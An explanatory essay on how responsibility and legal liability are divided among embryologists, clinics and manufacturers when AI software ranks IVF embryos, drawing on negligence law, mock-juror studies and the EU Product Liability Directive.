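Suppose a patient has two blastocysts, both suitable for transfer. The embryologist has graded one 4AA and the other 4BB and would choose the 4AA, but the software gives the 4BB a higher score. The embryologist could follow the score, in which case the doctor transfers the 4BB, or override it, in which case the doctor transfers the 4AA. Suppose that in both cases the patient does not become pregnant and the other embryo stays frozen.

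A failed transfer doesn't show that anyone made a mistake, whether the embryologist followed the AI or overrode it, because good embryos often fail. Fault depends on how the embryologist reached the decision. Suppose the time-lapse video of the transferred embryo showed a cell dividing abnormally, directly into three, and the embryologist never watched it. Skipping the video is the same mistake whether they did it because the AI's score was high or because the embryologist's grade was high.

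Other people were involved in both versions. The doctor, who is responsible for the whole cycle, may have known only which embryo the laboratory was thawing. The laboratory director decided whether embryologists must watch the video before accepting a score, and how many patients each one handles in a morning. The clinic bought the software and, as the employer, normally has to pay for its staff's negligence. Medical Economics (2025) lists validation, training, consent and auditing among an institution's duties.

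The manufacturer's responsibility differs most between the two versions. It could be largely to blame for the first failure if an update had distorted the scores or the software had analyzed the wrong embryo's video. It bears little responsibility for the second, because nobody used the software's advice.

### Why a person should have the last word

People usually argue that a human should make the final decision because someone must be answerable for it. A patient can ask an embryologist to explain a choice, complain to the clinic or sue. She can do none of this with a program, and no professional body can discipline one.

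This shows that someone must be responsible for the decision, but not that the same person must make it. A clinic could let software rank the embryos on its own and still accept full responsibility for the result, much as a railway is responsible for its automatic signals.

A better argument for overrides is that people know things that aren't in the software's data, such as the patient's history of miscarriage. But it supports only overrides based on that knowledge, not ones based just on preferring the look of the 4AA embryo.

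Another view is that professionals cannot delegate their duty of care to a tool. Many clinicians seem to accept this. In focus groups described in Medical Economics, 18 surgeons from the US and the EU generally agreed that they remain ultimately responsible even when they use AI. Radiologists are more divided. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcome, and another 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer. But the duty of care does not always require professionals to decide alone. If a score were reliably better than the embryologist's judgment, careful practice might mean following it.

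### The person nearest to the machine

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns that a person with formal control can end up taking the blame for a system they barely control. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but in a moral crumple zone the human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that the designers had given them misleading information and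 that managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

An embryologist looking at an unexplained score is in a similar position. The manufacturer knows how the model works and the clinic controls the workload, but the embryologist's name is on the record. But the operators had minutes to understand a failing reactor, while an embryologist can usually ignore the score, look at the embryos again and use the grades instead. Elish's argument fits the supervisor of an injection robot better. When a ranking is wrong, usually nobody notices, so nobody is blamed for the patient's loss.

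Ben Green makes a related argument about public agencies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Many laws let an agency use an algorithm as long as a person has some control over the final decision. If people cannot exercise that control effectively, the rule makes the algorithm acceptable without making it safe and reduces the pressure to examine the algorithm itself.

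The FDA's adjunctive label for embryo software has some of this structure, though the agency also required tests. Green's criticism applies mainly to ranking embryos, where the label protects patients less than it does in decisions to discard them.

Green wants agencies to show that people can oversee a particular algorithm before they adopt it. He does not conclude that agencies should remove the humans. For embryo ranking, that evidence would have to come from the missing experiment, which would test whether people catch plainly wrong scores.

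### What negligence law asks

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. American and German law share this framework, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). A clinician breaches the duty by falling short of what a competent professional would have done in the circumstances.

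That is hard to show when competent professionals disagree, as embryologists often do. If the embryologist in the example watched both videos and found nothing wrong, choosing either embryo would probably count as acceptable practice.

The best-known analysis of AI advice is *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Price, Gerke and Cohen. They considered eight scenarios, which vary by whether the AI recommends standard or nonstandard care, whether the advice is right, and whether the physician follows it. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they concluded that physicians would face liability only if they departed from standard care and the patient was injured. This happens in only two scenarios, when the physician rejects correct advice to give standard care or follows wrong advice to give nonstandard care.

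On this analysis, a physician is safest using AI only to confirm what they already planned to do. But AI used this way cannot improve the physician's decisions, because it never changes them.

Of the two versions, the analysis favors the override. ASRM still treats AI as an adjunct, so ordinary grading remains the standard. An embryologist who picks the better-graded embryo is following that standard, while one who picks the 4BB because of its AI score has departed from it, at least slightly.

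The standard of care can change. HealthExec reports that Price and colleagues expected courts to accept reliance on AI as a defense well before holding anyone liable for rejecting it. According to MedTech Dive, they also thought AI might eventually become part of standard care. Overriding a score would then need more justification than following it.

### What mock jurors think

Courts have decided few of these cases, so researchers have tested how ordinary people judge them. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor consults an AI about a chemotherapy dose and the patient comes to harm. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to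 7.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American and German adults. They also included German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The table shows the average ratings, where a higher number means less risk of liability.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
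|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

All four groups thought worst of the doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose. But that doctor both contradicted the AI and gave an unusual treatment, and people disliked both. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of contradicting the AI. In 2020, matching the AI's advice raised a doctor's rating by about 1.2 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. In 2023, it raised ratings from Americans by only about 0.4 points.

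Tacconelli and colleagues call the new result a replication. The pattern held, but the AI's influence was only about a third as large as before. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two survey panels may have differed.

These results conflict with the analysis by Price and colleagues, which implies that a doctor who gives standard care is safe from liability whatever the AI advises. In 2020, American adults rated giving the standard dose against the AI's advice less favorably than giving a nonstandard dose on its advice. However, the participants only read a short scenario, whereas real jurors hear competing experts and discuss the case together.

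The radiology experiments are closer to embryo selection because they involve judging an image. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers varied what the AI had found and whether participants learned how often it was wrong. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a 2026 experiment with 282 participants that used a similar case. Because the radiologist missed the bleeding, the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made it worse.

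| Study | What participants read | Judged against the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No AI | 56% |
| 2025 | AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| 2025 | AI also missed the bleed, error rate given | About 33% |
| 2025 | AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| 2026 | AI found the bleed, radiologist looked once, after the AI | Nearly 75% |
| 2026 | AI found the bleed, radiologist looked before and after the AI | 53% |

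The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but it makes some sense to judge them more harshly when the AI found the bleed, because its warning shows that the bleed was detectable and gave the radiologist a reason to look again. However, participants saw only a case in which the AI was right, not the false alarms that the same radiologist might have dismissed correctly. A court would therefore need to know the AI's error rate.

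The 2026 result suggests that the order of work matters legally. When the radiologist looked both before and after seeing the AI's finding, the share of participants who judged against the radiologist fell by about 22 percentage points, although the second look did not help the patient. Because the study had so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 points. The study also cannot show whether participants valued the independent first look or just the extra effort. If embryologists are judged similarly, one who records a choice before seeing the AI's score will be easier to defend after an override.

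### How fear of blame favors the score

Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, said in Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." They can protect themselves by ordering another scan, but the patient must undergo it and somebody has to pay for it. *Radiologist burnout* adds that some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, so a disagreement stays on file.

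Some doctors can order an extra scan to protect themselves from criticism, but an embryologist has no equivalent. The fertility doctor will transfer one embryo, and the simplest way for the embryologist to avoid criticism is to let the software choose it.

A rough calculation shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose that after a failed transfer, an embryologist has a 75% chance of being blamed if they overrode the score and a 50% chance if they followed it, as with the radiologist who missed the bleed. They think their own choice has a 60% chance of success and the software's has 50%. Overriding then carries a 30% risk of failing and being blamed (40% × 75%), and following carries a 25% risk (50% × 50%). An embryologist who cared only about blame would follow the score, even though this lowers the patient's chance of pregnancy by 10 percentage points. Overriding would be safer for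 them only if their own choice had more than a 67% chance of success.

Few failed transfers lead to a complaint, so the real risks are much smaller. But the incentive depends on the ratio between those risks, and criticism from a laboratory director could have the same effect as a lawsuit.

According to Radiology Business, Price and colleagues had the opposite worry, that fear of liability might lead physicians to reject useful AI advice that departs from standard care. The two predictions are compatible if clinicians mainly avoid whatever looks unusual. Choosing a lower-graded embryo because of an AI score is hard to defend while few laboratories use such scores, but overriding a score may be harder to defend once most do. Tobia and colleagues likewise predict that any legal incentive to accept AI advice will grow as AI becomes more common.

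### What the manufacturer owes

Manufacturers of medical AI have faced less legal risk than the people who use it. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 review of UK and Irish law, found courts reluctant to hold developers liable in healthcare. Sara Gerke, one of Price's co-authors, told Medical Economics in 2025 that physicians and hospitals still bear the burden of liability.

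The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, will soon change this by explicitly making software a product. Product liability is strict, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Several of its rules matter for software that only advises:

- A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its labeling and instructions, but also its reasonably foreseeable use. A manufacturer that instructs embryologists to grade first could still have a problem if it can foresee that many won't.
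- A third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. If a defective score and a careless embryologist together cause the damage, the manufacturer cannot escape liability by arguing that the embryologist should have caught the error.
- Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
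- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.
- A contract cannot limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

The directive may still do little for a patient whose transfer failed. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. Personal injury includes medically recognized psychological harm, so a patient who developed depression might qualify, but the list does not mention embryos or a lost chance of pregnancy. A wrong ranking is also not necessarily a defect, because nobody is entitled to expect that the top-scoring embryo will implant. A fault that attached scores to the wrong embryos would be a much clearer example of a defect.

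EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products that reach the market from that date. Software already on sale stays under the old rules. By August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and 12 countries had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany, one of the 12, published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) predicted in November that many countries would struggle to meet the deadline. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, though its government said it would be on time, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

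The German law goes further on evidence by also letting courts order disclosure from third parties. In a claim against a manufacturer, a court could order the clinic to disclose its records of scores and choices. Third parties may refuse to reveal trade secrets, and their refusal does not create a presumption against the manufacturer.

The directive does not cover negligence by the people who use AI. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in the ordinary liability rules, but formally withdrew it in late 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). Claims against a careless embryologist or clinic therefore still fall under national law. In the UK, Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on whether to treat software and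 AI as products.

### Why a bad ranking rarely reaches court

Proving causation is the biggest obstacle for a fertility patient, whomever she sues. In the ROVER panels where the software contradicted all five embryologists, its choices had a 63.1% success rate, compared with 54.5% for theirs. If 1,000 real patients had the same chances and their embryologists carelessly overrode the software every time, there would be 86 fewer pregnancies from the first transfer. But 455 patients would have a failed transfer, and nobody could tell which of them would have become pregnant with the other embryo.

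If a patient's embryos succeed or fail independently, about 63% of those 455 would have become pregnant with the software's choice. If most failures have a cause that affects both embryos, such as a problem with the womb, the figure could be as low as 19% (86 out of 455). Courts commonly ask whether the mistake more likely than not caused the loss. The answer would be yes at 63% and no at 19%, and nobody can measure how often the embryos' failures share a cause. Expert witnesses could not do much better by grading the embryos by eye. *Artificial Intelligence in Routine IVF Practice* lists poor prediction of live birth among the main limitations of that method.

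The frozen embryo makes the claim even smaller. If the patient later has a baby from it, she has lost some months and the cost of a transfer, and perhaps suffered a good deal of distress. If it fails too, the original choice probably made no difference. The loss is more serious if she can't return for another transfer or the embryo doesn't survive thawing.

A missed tumor can be pointed out on the scan afterward, but nobody can point to the part of a blastocyst that made it fail. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality on an image, jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse the person who missed it.

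No court appears to have ruled on an AI ranking of embryos, but one may still do so, because lawsuits over new technology take time. Berlin found that in Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuits came more than ten years after the introduction of ultrasound, eight years after that of CT scanning and four years after that of MRI.

The fertility cases that lead to large payments involve losses that are easy to see. In 2021, a federal jury in San Francisco awarded about $15 million to five patients whose frozen eggs or embryos were in a storage tank that failed at Pacific Fertility Center. The jury assigned 90% of the responsibility to the tank's manufacturer and 10% to the clinic. A mix-up is even easier to see because a DNA test can prove it. In 2025, the Australian company Monash IVF disclosed that a patient had given birth to another couple's child after staff transferred the wrong embryo.

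The closest precedent for a faulty embryo score also involves Monash IVF, which agreed in 2024 to pay A$56 million, without admitting liability, to settle a class action by more than 700 patients. They alleged that an inaccurate genetic test had led to the loss of viable embryos. Like an AI score, the test assessed embryos and influenced which ones the clinic kept. A clinic that uses AI scores to discard embryos takes on a similar legal risk, which it mostly avoids if the scores only affect the order of transfers.

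The Australian case also shows the advantage of suing as a group. One failed transfer can't prove a fault, but a fault that affects hundreds of patients may show up in the statistics. Cutajar (2026), in *Defective By Design*, discusses EU court rulings that let claimants establish a defect from the failure rate of a group of products. Patients could try the same approach with embryo software if clinics pooled their records of scores and outcomes.

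### Ways to divide responsibility

The table compares four ways to assign responsibility in the two versions of the case.

| Who answers | Score followed | Score overridden | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever made the final choice | Embryologist | Embryologist | Ignores those who built the software and set the laboratory's rules |
| The manufacturer, for defects | Manufacturer, if the score was defective | Nobody | Most wrong rankings are not defects |
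| The clinic, for everything in its laboratory | Clinic | Clinic | The clinic cannot inspect or repair the model |
| Each party, for what it controlled | Manufacturer for the score, director for the procedure, embryologist for the check | Director for the procedure, embryologist for the reason | Hard to work out, and each party can blame the others |

Assigning responsibility to whoever had control is the fairest of these approaches. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* describes a similar rule as the usual one: the person who could have anticipated and prevented the harm is responsible. In the example of the unwatched video, the embryologist is responsible if the laboratory required them to watch it and gave them time. The director is responsible if the schedule made this impossible. If the software displayed another embryo's video, the manufacturer is responsible, because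 watching it would not have helped.

A patient cannot investigate a laboratory's schedule or a company's code. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* warns that opaque AI makes it hard to establish what caused an error, and this lets each party blame another. A sensible solution is to make the clinic responsible to the patient for any careless or defective step in its laboratory, and let it recover the money from whoever controlled that step. She would deal with one organization, and the party able to prevent the next mistake would still bear the cost.

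Medical Economics notes that agreements between hospitals and vendors can shift liability long before a case reaches court. A clinic that gives up its right to recover its losses from the manufacturer will pay for errors that only the manufacturer can fix, and the manufacturer will have less reason to fix them.
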